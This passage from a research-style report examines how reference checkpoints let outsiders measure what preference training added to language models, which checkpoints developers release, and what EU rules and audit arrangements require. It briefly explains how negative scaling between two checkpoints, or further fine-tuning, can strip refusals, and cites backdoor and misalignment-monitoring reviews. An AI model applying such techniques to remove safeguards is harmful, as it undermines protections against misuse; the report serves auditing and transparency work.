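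They also used a borrowed pair of checkpoints, Gemma 4 4B and its earlier checkpoint, to predict whether two Qwen models' attempts at airline customer service tasks had succeeded. The AUC was 0.754 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.727 for Qwen3 14B, compared with 0.720 and 0.739 using each model's own pair. There were only 50 tasks, but on this evidence a user who wants to judge a model's attempts doesn't need that model's reference.

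### Strengthening or weakening preference training

Borrowing doesn't work for a user who wants to adjust a model's own preference training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, do this while the model generates text, without any retraining. They raise the ratio between the two models to a power λ:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^λ / Z_λ(x)

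where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ at 0 the result is the reference, and with λ at 1 it is the released model. With λ at 2 it is the model that the same reward would have produced at the optimum with half the beta. The contrastive decoding that auditors use is the same formula with λ equal to 1 + w.

Z_λ(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time, as an approximation. At each position they draw the next token from the combined logits

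λ × ℓ + (1 − λ) × ℓ_ref

where ℓ and ℓ_ref are the logits of the released model and the reference.

The formula needs both models because λ should multiply only the trained-in preference, but the released model's probabilities also contain the inherited one. Without the reference, the formula reduces to π(y | x)^λ, the ordinary temperature setting, which makes likely answers likelier regardless of which preference made them likely. The table applies λ = 2 to the earlier three-answer example, in which preference training lowered A's probability from 0.60 to 0.50.

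| Answer | Released model | SFT reference | Base model as reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Only the SFT reference isolates the effect of preference training. If the user substitutes the base model, they also double the effect of SFT, which had made A more likely. Liu and colleagues suggest using the public base models of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as references, which is reasonable for someone who wants to scale the effects of all training after pretraining.

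With the right reference, the approximation seems to be good. Liu and colleagues trained summarization models at several values of beta and compared them with scaled versions of a single model, with λ between 0.5 and 10. The same settings generally gave better summaries with both approaches. Very high values of λ can still ruin the text. When they asked Zephyr 7B how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10, the warning lost coherence.

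Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for generation, as *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) points out. A developer can avoid this overhead by using scaling to find a good setting and then retraining once with it. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

### What can stand in for the missing checkpoint?

For any substitute reference s, the log-ratio splits in the same way as the sum over training stages:

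log( π / π_s ) = log( π / π_ref ) + log( π_ref / π_s )

Users can compute the left-hand side, but they want the first term on the right. The last term is the error. For the polite and blunt refusals, suppose the SFT checkpoint favoured the polite one by 20 in log-probability and the released model favours it by 15, so preference training moved the gap by −5. The substitutes in the table are hypothetical.

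| Reference | Its gap | Apparent effect of preference training | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True SFT checkpoint | 20 | −5 | – |
| Public base model | −2 | +17 | the effect of SFT |
| SFT model retrained from published data | 18 | −3 | differences between two training runs |
| Earlier release from the same SFT checkpoint | 12 | +3 | that release's own preference training, with its sign reversed |
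| Smaller SFT model | 11 | +4 | differences in size and training |

The public base model is the obvious substitute reference, and its error is the easiest to interpret. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT also fits an implicit reward, with the base model as its reference. They show that the goal of matching example answers while staying close to the base model reduces to the usual SFT loss, for one way of measuring the match. On this view, a log-ratio against the base model mixes a reward learned from example answers with one learned from preference pairs. The SFT part may well be larger. Wang and colleagues give usual learning rates that are 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO, although the learning rate is only a rough guide to how far a model moves.

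Oh and colleagues measured the loss from this substitution in a case where they knew the true reference. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning on two puzzle games, then used the log-ratio to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, using the true reference led to a successful attempt every time. Using the base model, Qwen2.5 3B, as the reference improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where a move succeeds only 80 percent of the time, both references helped by about the same amount, and neither came close to the best possible choice.

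They also made a substitute reference by averaging the weights of the base and final models. In Sokoban, this recovered about 60 percent of the difference between the base model and the true reference. But on the airline tasks, simple averaging mostly made Qwen3.5 9B's scores worse, while a more elaborate way of merging the weights usually improved them. There is no general reason to expect averaging to work. Averaging the log-probabilities of complete answers instead of the weights would shrink the log-ratio but leave the ranking the same, so any improvement must come from how the network responds to averaged weights, which users can't check without the true reference.

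If the developer has published the data and settings, users can retrain the SFT model and avoid the main error that comes from using the base model as the reference. They can estimate the remaining error by training two or three copies with different random seeds. If the copies give opposite signs for an effect, the data don't support a conclusion. Matching signs are weaker evidence, because an undocumented setting would bias all the copies in the same direction.

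An earlier release can be an exact reference or a misleading one, depending on where the new training started. For example, the previous release is the right reference for measuring what the extra reinforcement learning changed in Olmo 3.1's reasoning model. But if two releases were trained separately from the same SFT checkpoint, any tendency that preference training gave them equally will cancel out. If that training made both models equally polite, a user comparing them could wrongly conclude that the developer had never trained the newer one to be polite.

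Subtracting a smaller model's log-probabilities directly works poorly, even if the models share a tokenizer, because larger models predict most text better and the log-ratio will include that difference. In the privacy audit described earlier, a smaller distilled model was no better than no reference. It makes more sense to compare the smaller model with its own reference. If preference training moved the smaller model's gap from 11 to 7 in the example, the result is −4, close to the true −5. This assumes that the same training affects both sizes alike. Using a small public version of a closed model requires the same assumption. Mitchell and colleagues' success in combining small and large models gives it some support.

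Sometimes users don't know which base model a released model came from. Developers can put a fingerprint in a model's weights so that others can trace its descendants, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such signals are harder to preserve once people can modify the weights. Users can also compare the released model with several candidates and pick the closest, but that may be a sibling or a descendant, and a wrong reference can be worse than none. Even a correct match is usually only a public base model, so the log-ratio still includes the effect of SFT.

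Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered the weights that models had before fine-tuning, but only in some special cases, so their method isn't a general remedy.

### Is the published checkpoint the right one?

Even when a developer publishes a reference, users may want to check that training used it. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit almost certainly changes the string. If the hash of a user's download matches the one the developer announced, the download is the same file the developer hashed. If the developer announced the hash before releasing the model, a match also shows that nobody has swapped the file since the announcement.

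The hash can't show whether the developer used the file as the reference in training. A developer who uploads the wrong SFT checkpoint will publish a valid hash of it. A mismatch is inconclusive too, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash. If the training software recorded the hash when loading the reference, users who trust the log could connect the file to a particular run.

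A more direct test is to compare log-probabilities. Developers who compute the reference's log-probabilities before training could publish them for a few hundred preference pairs. A user could then run the checkpoint on the same pairs, and the results should match except for small rounding differences between machines. With the training pairs, beta and the final model, the user could also recompute the DPO loss at the end of the run and compare it with the developer's log. The loss at the start can't identify the reference, because it is the same for any reference that training started from.

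A dishonest developer could still publish figures calculated from a different checkpoint. The strongest test is to repeat the training. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, propose recording models and datasets as a network. Each link is a training run, recorded with its exact command and code version, and users can try to reproduce a link by running it again. To test a claimed reference, a user would run DPO from it with the published pairs and settings, then compare the result with the released model. The two probably won't match exactly, so the user would also repeat the run from another plausible checkpoint, such as an SFT model from slightly earlier in training. If the claimed reference is genuine, its run should end closer to the released model than the other run does.

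## Which checkpoints do developers release, and why do they withhold the others?

Whether a model's reference checkpoint is public depends largely on who made the model. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sorts language models into three levels of openness. Users can reach closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini only through hosted services. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama publish checkpoints that anyone can run and train further, but they generally withhold the exact pretraining data, its order and the full training state. Open-recipe models such as Olmo also come with training code, settings, checkpoints and reconstructible data. Ai2 calls its own releases of this kind "fully open" in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). For Apertus, Xu and colleagues also count publishing the charter of values behind the model's behaviour as part of full openness.

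None of these definitions requires developers to release an SFT checkpoint. Luo and colleagues focus on pretraining, and a developer could publish hundreds of pretraining checkpoints without releasing anything from between SFT and the final model. The only way to know whether an SFT checkpoint is available is to check each model.

### What is public in December 2026

The table shows what developers had released as of December 5, 2026. "Unchecked" means that the checkpoint may well be public, but confirming this would require checking the developer's own model card. A dash means that the stage or data doesn't apply.

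| Model | Base | SFT | Preference-trained | Final | Preference data | Reference named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | yes | yes | yes | yes | answer pool and pairs | starting checkpoint only |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | yes | yes | as the final model | yes | answer pool and pairs | starting checkpoint only |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | implied by stage order |
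| Tulu 3 8B | yes, from Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | implied by stage order |
| Olmicro | yes, five sizes | – | – | – | – | – |
| DR Tulu 2 4B | unchecked | unchecked | – | yes | – | unchecked |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | not planned in July | not planned in July | not planned in July | yes | no | no single one |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | unchecked | unchecked | unchecked | yes | unchecked | "Kimi K3" as starting model |
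| Latest open Qwen (Alibaba), DeepSeek, Gemma (Google) and gpt-oss (OpenAI) | unchecked | unchecked | unchecked | yes | unchecked | unchecked |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini | no | no | no | no | unchecked | unchecked |

Apertus 1.5 8B has the fullest set of checkpoints, with separate downloads for the base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and final models. For the 70B model, the release list has no checkpoint between reinforcement learning and the final model, although two DPO stages, one offline and one online, come between them. With the listed checkpoints, outsiders can measure the combined effect of these stages but can't separate them. Xu and colleagues keep major intermediate checkpoints as branches of the final models' repositories, so the missing one may be there. The published preference pairs come from a fixed pool of annotated answers. The release list doesn't mention the pairs that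 the 8B model generated during online DPO.

Ettinger and colleagues also published Olmo 3's training logs, which can help establish what a run loaded. Ai2's two newest releases are less useful for studying preference training. On November 30, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The models have no preference stage to inspect, but anyone who runs DPO on one will know exactly which checkpoint is the reference.

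A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a research agent trained by reinforcement learning on search tasks. Ai2 offers the weights, method, training infrastructure and simulated search environments, which include the questions and grading criteria. Outsiders can therefore read what training rewarded instead of inferring it from a log-ratio, but they would still need the starting checkpoint to see what training changed.

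Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, seems to have become less open with checkpoints from earlier stages of training. Its collection page *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists both K2-Base and K2-Instruct. A year later, its announcement page for the next generation, *Kimi-K3* (2026), listed only the finished model as a planned download, though Moonshot may have added a base model since. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the company also published a technical report, software for running the model efficiently and tools for running agents. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* adds that Moonshot described how it collected the training data but didn't release the data.

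Even a cooperative developer might find it hard to name K3's reference. A set of third-party notes on the technical report, *Kimi K3*, describes SFT, then nine expert models trained by reinforcement learning for different domains and levels of effort, then distillation from several teachers into one model. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. If the final model matched expert k perfectly on that expert's prompts, and if the expert had started from the SFT checkpoint and reached its optimum with a penalty of β_k, then on those prompts

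r_k(x, y) = β_k log( π_final(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + c(x)

where r_k is the reward that trained the expert. So the SFT checkpoint would be the useful one to publish, together with up to nine values of beta. Distillation is never perfect, though, and the formula would break down on prompts where the final model learned from more than one expert.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which has two possible meanings that Moonshot could distinguish with one more sentence. If training continued from the published K3, comparing the two models isolates what the new training added. If Moonshot instead went back to K3's base model and repeated post-training with more computing power, the published K3 is a sibling and would be a misleading reference.

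Alibaba and Google released base models for the earlier Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 generations, and researchers used them in several of the experiments described above. *Represented but misread* used only the base and final versions of Qwen3 8B. Alibaba may not have published any checkpoints in between, but the paper's choice of models doesn't prove that.

### The trend in pretraining disclosure

The evidence about pretraining is more systematic. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no requirements, such as disclosing the size of the training data or the hardware. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 requirements, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. No open-weight release met more than 10, while every fully open one met at least 14. Some of that gap comes from the grouping itself, because releases were classified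 partly by access to their data and code.

Developers don't reliably disclose more with newer releases. Islam and Zaman compared 24 releases with the next one in the same family, and the score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 and Gemma's from 5 to 4, while Qwen's dropped to 3 for two releases and then returned to 5. A score could fall without anyone withdrawing a document, because Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the later release explicitly said it still applied. That rule is sensible given the two readings of "Kimi K3".

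OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 met three requirements that OLMo 2 had missed and missed three that OLMo 2 had met. One of the three it missed was the requirement on model dependencies, which concerns the base model's development path.

The study leaves out SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so its scores aren't evidence about reference checkpoints. On its page for Tulu 3, Ai2 calls fine-tuning data the most important part of the process and often the least transparent. If that still holds, a similar study of post-training would probably find lower scores. Encouragingly, all 41 releases met the requirement to describe their pretraining stages, so developers are evidently willing to say what they did and in what order.

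### Why post-training stays internal

Some checkpoints may stay private without anyone deciding to withhold them. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, ranging from volunteer groups to large companies. Collaboration was selective and centralized early in development and became broad only after release. Linåker and colleagues describe post-training as the stage that gets a base model ready for its official release. By that description, an SFT checkpoint is unfinished work, and a team could easily leave it on an internal server out of habit.

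Developers also have deliberate reasons to withhold checkpoints. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each reason applies once the final weights are public.

| Reason | Base model | SFT checkpoint | Naming the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive value | strong | moderate | slight |
| Copying by distillation | slight | slight | none |
| Legal exposure | moderate | moderate | slight, unless a licence applies |
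| Storage and support | slight | slight | none |
| Misuse | moderate, more for very large models | depends on what SFT taught | none |

### Competitors and copying

The complete sets of checkpoints in the first table come from a non-profit institute and a group of public research institutions, neither of which has to protect a commercial lead. This is consistent with the idea that developers withhold checkpoints mainly because of competition, but the sample of developers is too small to prove it.

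A base model is the most useful checkpoint to a rival, who can apply new post-training without undoing someone else's first. Moonshot was already wary of large companies building on its work when it released K2. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a K2 licence clause that requires any product using the model or a derivative to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

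An SFT checkpoint is less valuable as a product when a better final model is available, but releasing it can reveal part of the training recipe. The diffing methods that help auditors would help competitors just as much, though broad preference training probably reveals much less than the narrow training used in most tests of these methods. Developers and auditors face the same trade-off, because a checkpoint that revealed nothing about preference training would be useless for inspecting it.

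Political support for open models doesn't necessarily lead companies to release more checkpoints. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes a debate about whether Chinese companies would stop releasing their best models, much of it about their ability to make money. In the week of the K3 announcement, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source, but a company can honour that commitment by releasing only its final weights.

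The risk of distillation gives closed developers a stronger reason to withhold SFT checkpoints than it gives open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI has warned against distillation, and that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency views Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. A closed developer that published its SFT checkpoint would reveal much more than any copier could learn from text answers. But once the final weights are public, a copier can collect unlimited answers and every log-probability from them, and an SFT checkpoint would usually be a worse teacher. K3's nine experts might be better teachers than the final model in their own domains, which is a reason to withhold the experts but not the SFT checkpoint they may have started from.

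### Lawsuits and licences

The privacy audit of LLaDA showed that publishing an earlier checkpoint makes it easier to prove what the next stage trained on. This applies to SFT data when the base model is public, and to preference data when the SFT checkpoint is public. Linåker and colleagues list copyright in training data and model outputs, along with privacy law, among the legal problems open projects face. A developer that trained on private conversations or unlicensed books therefore has a reason to withhold the checkpoint from just before that training.

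An SFT checkpoint might also preserve evidence of distillation, because it comes straight after the stage that imitates example answers. If those answers came from a rival's model without permission, its habits should be easier to recognize there than after preference training and reinforcement learning have changed the model further. (Ettinger and colleagues avoided the problem by saying openly that they used GPT-4.1.)

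These reasons are good only from the developer's point of view. A person whose private messages ended up in the training data would want the audit to work. The Apertus project shows another way to reduce the exposure. Xu and colleagues trained only on openly available data, excluded restrictively licensed material and applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively, so a successful audit would mostly confirm what is already in their published data list.

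Naming the reference checkpoint exposes no data, but it can reveal that the developer must credit another company. A company that built a popular product on K2, for example, would have to credit Moonshot whether or not it named the model, but naming it would make that obligation public. A developer that trained its own base model doesn't have this problem.

### Storage and support

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison lists the download at 1.56 terabytes. Storing a second file that size would cost about $40 a month, assuming a price of $25 per terabyte. K3's weights are heavily compressed, and an SFT checkpoint from before compression could take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which would cost $140 a month to store. Downloads cost extra, but either amount is tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

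Smaller developers also release multiple versions of their models. Luo and colleagues, a university team that spent less than $6,900 on computing to train its best model, published ten versions of their two-billion-weight model. If all 1,707 Olmicro checkpoints were as large as the biggest model and stored at two bytes per weight, they would take up about 9.2 terabytes in total, as much as six copies of K3.

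The cost of support is harder to estimate. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that people who use models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, often ask for documentation, help or wider access. But few people download early checkpoints. In November 2025, Moonshot's collection page showed 4,700 downloads for K2-Base, 96,300 for K2-Instruct and 220,000 for K2-Thinking. Low demand means little extra work for the developer, but also little commercial reward for releasing an early checkpoint. A developer could publish an SFT checkpoint with a note that it comes without support.

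### How much risk does an earlier checkpoint add?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that once a developer has released a model's weights it can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios also reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, reply that closed developers stand to gain from rules that make it harder for competitors to release models. This commercial interest doesn't refute Amodei's argument, which applies to every checkpoint, and especially to base models, because they have had little or no training to refuse dangerous requests.

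When the final weights are already public, releasing an earlier checkpoint seems, in several cases, to let people do very little that they couldn't do already. Anyone with the final weights can train them further, and refusals don't reliably survive further training. Razin and colleagues accidentally more than halved one Llama model's refusal rate, so doing it deliberately would presumably be easier.

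Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that an SFT checkpoint may even refuse harmful requests more often than the final model. Earlier checkpoints are also usually less capable, so someone looking for help with a difficult attack would normally do better with the final model.

The fake credit card instructions from Zephyr 7B's reference are one piece of evidence on the other side. Anyone with both checkpoints can also push a model past its starting point without training, by making λ negative in the previous section's scaling formula. Suppose the reference refuses a request half the time and the final model refuses it 90 percent of the time. Preference training multiplied the odds of refusing by nine, so setting λ to −1 divides the reference's odds by nine, and the combined model refuses only 10 percent of the time. The experiments described earlier used only zero and positive values, so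 it isn't clear how coherent the answers would be with a negative one.

The extra risk is also larger for very large models. Just holding K3's compressed weights takes twenty processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and retraining the model to remove its refusals would take more. A base model without refusals would save an attacker that retraining. The saving is small for a model with eight billion weights, because many people can afford to retrain it.

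Developers have the clearest reason to withhold a checkpoint when it was trained on dangerous material that they later removed. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The predecessor had scored 33 percent. A version trained with that material would be more dangerous than the released model, so Moonshot has good reason to withhold it. But K3, the named starting point, is much weaker at hacking and already public.

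Before deciding whether to release an earlier checkpoint, a developer can run the same misuse tests on it as on the final model. If the SFT checkpoint is no more capable and refuses about as often, publishing it adds little risk beyond that of the final weights. Xu and colleagues put Apertus's stage checkpoints behind the same gated download as the final models, which requires users to accept an acceptable use policy. This discourages careless use and lets the team send updates to users, but it can't stop someone from passing on a copy.

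Releasing an SFT checkpoint adds more risk when the model is closed, because the final weights are not already public. For a frontier model, the checkpoint would give outsiders most of what pretraining produced, including any dangerous knowledge, and the developer could never take it back. Competition and misuse are both strong reasons to keep it private. Neither justifies refusing to say which checkpoint served as the reference, since the name would not help an attacker and would help a rival very little.

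## What should developers release so that others can inspect trained-in preferences?

A developer can help outsiders inspect its preference training without publishing more weights by saying which checkpoint was the reference and how the loss used it. The table lists disclosure options from least to most, and outsiders can compute more with each further disclosure. "Existing" means that a rule already calls for something similar or that some developers already do it, and "derived" means that the option follows from what is required to compute the implicit reward.

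| What the developer provides | What others can compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the reference and settings | the correct implicit reward if both checkpoints are already public, otherwise nothing | derived |
| A service that scores answers under both checkpoints | the implicit reward of any answer they submit, and which answers the reference already favoured | derived |
| Supervised access for auditors | anything that needs both sets of weights, while the access lasts | existing for final models, derived for references |
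| The reference's weights | the same, for anyone, at any time | existing |
| Every stage checkpoint | the log-ratio of each stage | existing |
| The preference data | which pairs probably taught a behaviour | existing |

The preference data can't replace the reference checkpoint, as researchers saw when a harmlessness dataset made Olmo less safe. If developers release both, researchers can also repeat the training on edited data.

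### A record of the reference

The record for one preference stage would fit on half a page of a model card. The entries here are invented.

| Entry | Example | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, with file hash | SFT checkpoint, update 8,200 | subtracting the wrong model |
| Starting checkpoint | same as the reference | mistaking differences that existed before training for its effects |
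| Changes to the reference during the run | none | measuring the whole run instead of the part since the last change |
| Loss | DPO, not divided by length | ranking long and short answers wrongly |
| Beta | 0.1 | misjudging how strong a preference is |
| Prompt template | exact text, including the system prompt | scoring prompts in a format that training never used |
| Stage order | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | attributing a change to the wrong stage |

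The prompt template matters because an answer's log-probability depends on everything that comes before it. Suppose DPO used a system prompt that asks for politeness. With that prompt, the log-probability of a polite refusal is 20 higher than that of a blunt one under the reference and 15 higher under the final model, so training changed the gap by −5. Without the system prompt, the figures might be 11 and 13, a change of +2. Both results are correct for their prompts, but only the first describes the reward that DPO fitted.

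For a reinforcement learning stage, developers would record which fixed model the KL penalty used, or that there was no penalty, and what supplied the reward.

For Olmo 3, whose checkpoints are public, the record would confirm which checkpoint was the reference, which outsiders now infer from the order of the training stages. For a closed model, outsiders still couldn't calculate the implicit rewards, but the hash would commit the developer to a particular file, which an auditor could ask to see years later.

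### What do EU documentation rules ask for?

The EU's documentation rules come close to requiring such a record but don't mention the reference checkpoint. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the AI Act's list of what developers of general-purpose models must document, which includes training techniques, key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For models that pose systemic risk (in practice, the most capable ones), developers must also describe "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". A paragraph about DPO that left out the reference could satisfy both requirements. Annex XII, on the European Commission's website, covers what developers must tell companies that build on their models, including information about data, formats and licences, but it doesn't mention the reference either.

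The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, turns Annex XI into a *Model Documentation Form*. Developers use it to give evidence that a model is authentic, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed", but this applies only to the released model. They also list the models they modified or fine-tuned, but only those "previously placed on the market". A company that fine-tunes Llama therefore has to name it, while one that runs DPO on its own unpublished SFT checkpoint has nothing to list. The form's sample description of training mentions ten passes through a dataset of human preferences but doesn't name a reference.

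The public may never see the completed form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers give information to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, on request, and the Code only encourages them to consider publishing it. The chapter also exempts free and open-source models that meet the Act's conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. It may therefore not cover many of the models whose checkpoints outsiders could compare.

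Even without a better form, the AI Office can use the chapter to request "any additional information" it needs for its tasks, which could include the name of a reference checkpoint. Companies that build on a model can also ask for more information and should normally get an answer within 14 days, but they have to show that they need it to understand the model and comply with the Act.

### Scoring answers without releasing weights

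A developer that won't publish its reference checkpoint could still run it for other people. Users would submit a prompt and an answer, and the service would return the log-probability of each token under the reference and the final model. For the polite and blunt refusals, users would get the reference's two scores, which they can't work out from the final model.

With such a service, users could run many of the tests described earlier, such as scoring several phrasings of an answer, comparing benchmark results with and without the reference, or checking whether one odd token accounts for most of a log-ratio. The reference's own scores would reveal inherited preferences. A more cautious developer could return only the difference in implicit reward between two answers, but this would hide those preferences. For example, the service would return zero for both of the models that answered "Love"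 and "Freedom" in opposite proportions.

The service would be much less useful to auditors who don't know what to look for. Diff Mining compares every token in the vocabulary at 30,000 positions. If the service scored one continuation at a time, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would require 3.84 billion scores from each model. The developer could instead run Diff Mining and return the list of 100 tokens, which would show auditors where to look while revealing few of the underlying probabilities.

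Instead of running a service, a developer could simply publish a file of about 12,000 numbers, the log-probabilities of every RewardBench answer under both checkpoints. The file would cover only those answers, and a developer that chose its own test set could leave out embarrassing prompts. Outsiders should therefore choose the prompts, preferably after the developer has published the hashes of both checkpoints.

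Requiring registration and limiting queries would reduce the risk that the scores help competitors copy the model or expose its training data. If the final model is open-weight, anyone can already compute its log-probabilities, so only the reference checkpoint's would be new.

### What access do outside evaluators get?

The Code of Practice goes further on access than on documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought, and the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". An appendix says evaluation teams should have access, as appropriate, to "model activations, gradients, logits". Such access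 would be enough for Diff Mining and for comparing activations if it applied to both checkpoints.

The version with the fewest safety mitigations is often a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse. It could be the reference, for instance if safety training was a separate last stage. But if a developer trains the released model and the helpful-only model separately from the same SFT checkpoint, and both runs multiply the odds of a flattering answer by ten, comparing the two models won't reveal the increase. The Code also asks for this version only "if it exists", so developers don't have to make one.

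(The chapter uses the phrase "safe reference model" for something else: a model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable, and against which it can compare a newer model.)

Under the Code, developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

| Text | Must developers name the reference? | Must they keep it? | Must they share it? |
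|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | silent | silent | silent |
| Code of Practice, transparency | only if it was already on the market | silent on weights, 10 years for documents | silent |
| Code of Practice, safety and security | silent | silent on weights, 10 years for documents | only if it is the version with the fewest safety mitigations |
| Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models | silent | silent | silent |

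The framework in the last row, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, recommends giving auditors full access to a model's weights and internal states. It mainly addresses misuse after release, so it covers how far someone could push the final weights rather than what an earlier stage of training added.

### What can a reviewer learn from private material?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed private material from Anthropic several times. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They tended to agree with Anthropic that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. But they thought the risk was low mostly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards and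 alignment training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

A member of the public couldn't have reached that last conclusion from the public report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording.

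Still, reading an internal report is very different from running the checkpoints. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the specific processes used to train its models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. That is a claim about what training added. A reviewer with checkpoints from before and after each stage could look for evidence against it, while a reviewer with only the report has to judge the argument. (Finding nothing wouldn't prove the claim, since diffing methods have so far found little in broadly trained models.)

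METR has since had much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and gave them company hardware and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the resulting risk analysis, but it can redact non-public information.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but says Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted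 evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

An audit of preferences could avoid some of this problem, because its results can be numbers. Suppose an auditor writes 200 prompts, each with two answers, and finds that training favoured the more flattering answer for 170 of them. Publishing the prompts, answers and reward differences would reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The auditor and developer could agree before the audit that the auditor may always publish results of this kind. If the developer also ran a scoring service, other people could check the results.

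### Would a small public version of a closed model help?

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a small "analog" of it, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights, one to three months later. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, including $70,000 for the initial training and $12,000 for distillation from the large model. That estimate may be too low for the largest models, since an analog of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need between 14 and 140 billion weights.

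The case for analogs depends on evidence that safety methods transfer from small models to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers found a change to a small model's activations that switched off a backdoor. When they adapted this change to two larger models, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100 percent to below 5 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that this research is at an early stage and that large models may behave in ways their analogs don't.

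The proposal's main weakness for inspecting trained-in preferences is that the analog is post-trained by distillation. It learns to imitate the finished model, which already combines the effects of SFT, preference training and everything else. Comparing the analog before and after distillation would measure all these effects together, much as using a base model as the reference does. The proposal also budgets for some reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it doesn't require developers to release a checkpoint from before that step.

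One remedy would be to distil twice. The laboratory would first train the small model to imitate the large model's SFT checkpoint, save a copy, and then continue training it to imitate the large model after preference training. If both distillations were perfect,

log( π_small,after / π_small,SFT ) = log( π_large,after / π_large,SFT )

so anyone could compute the large model's log-ratio from two small public files. Going by the proposal's own prices, the second distillation would add about 13 percent to the cost. Real distillation is imperfect, and its errors could easily hide a small trained-in preference. Starting the second distillation from the result of the first should let some of the errors cancel. The laboratory could measure the rest by comparing the small and large log-ratios on a few thousand answers and publishing the correlation.

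The other remedy is to put the small model through the same stages as the large one and publish its SFT and preference-trained checkpoints. Researchers would then know exactly what preference training did to the small model, but would have to assume it did much the same to the large one.

### A norm for open-weight developers

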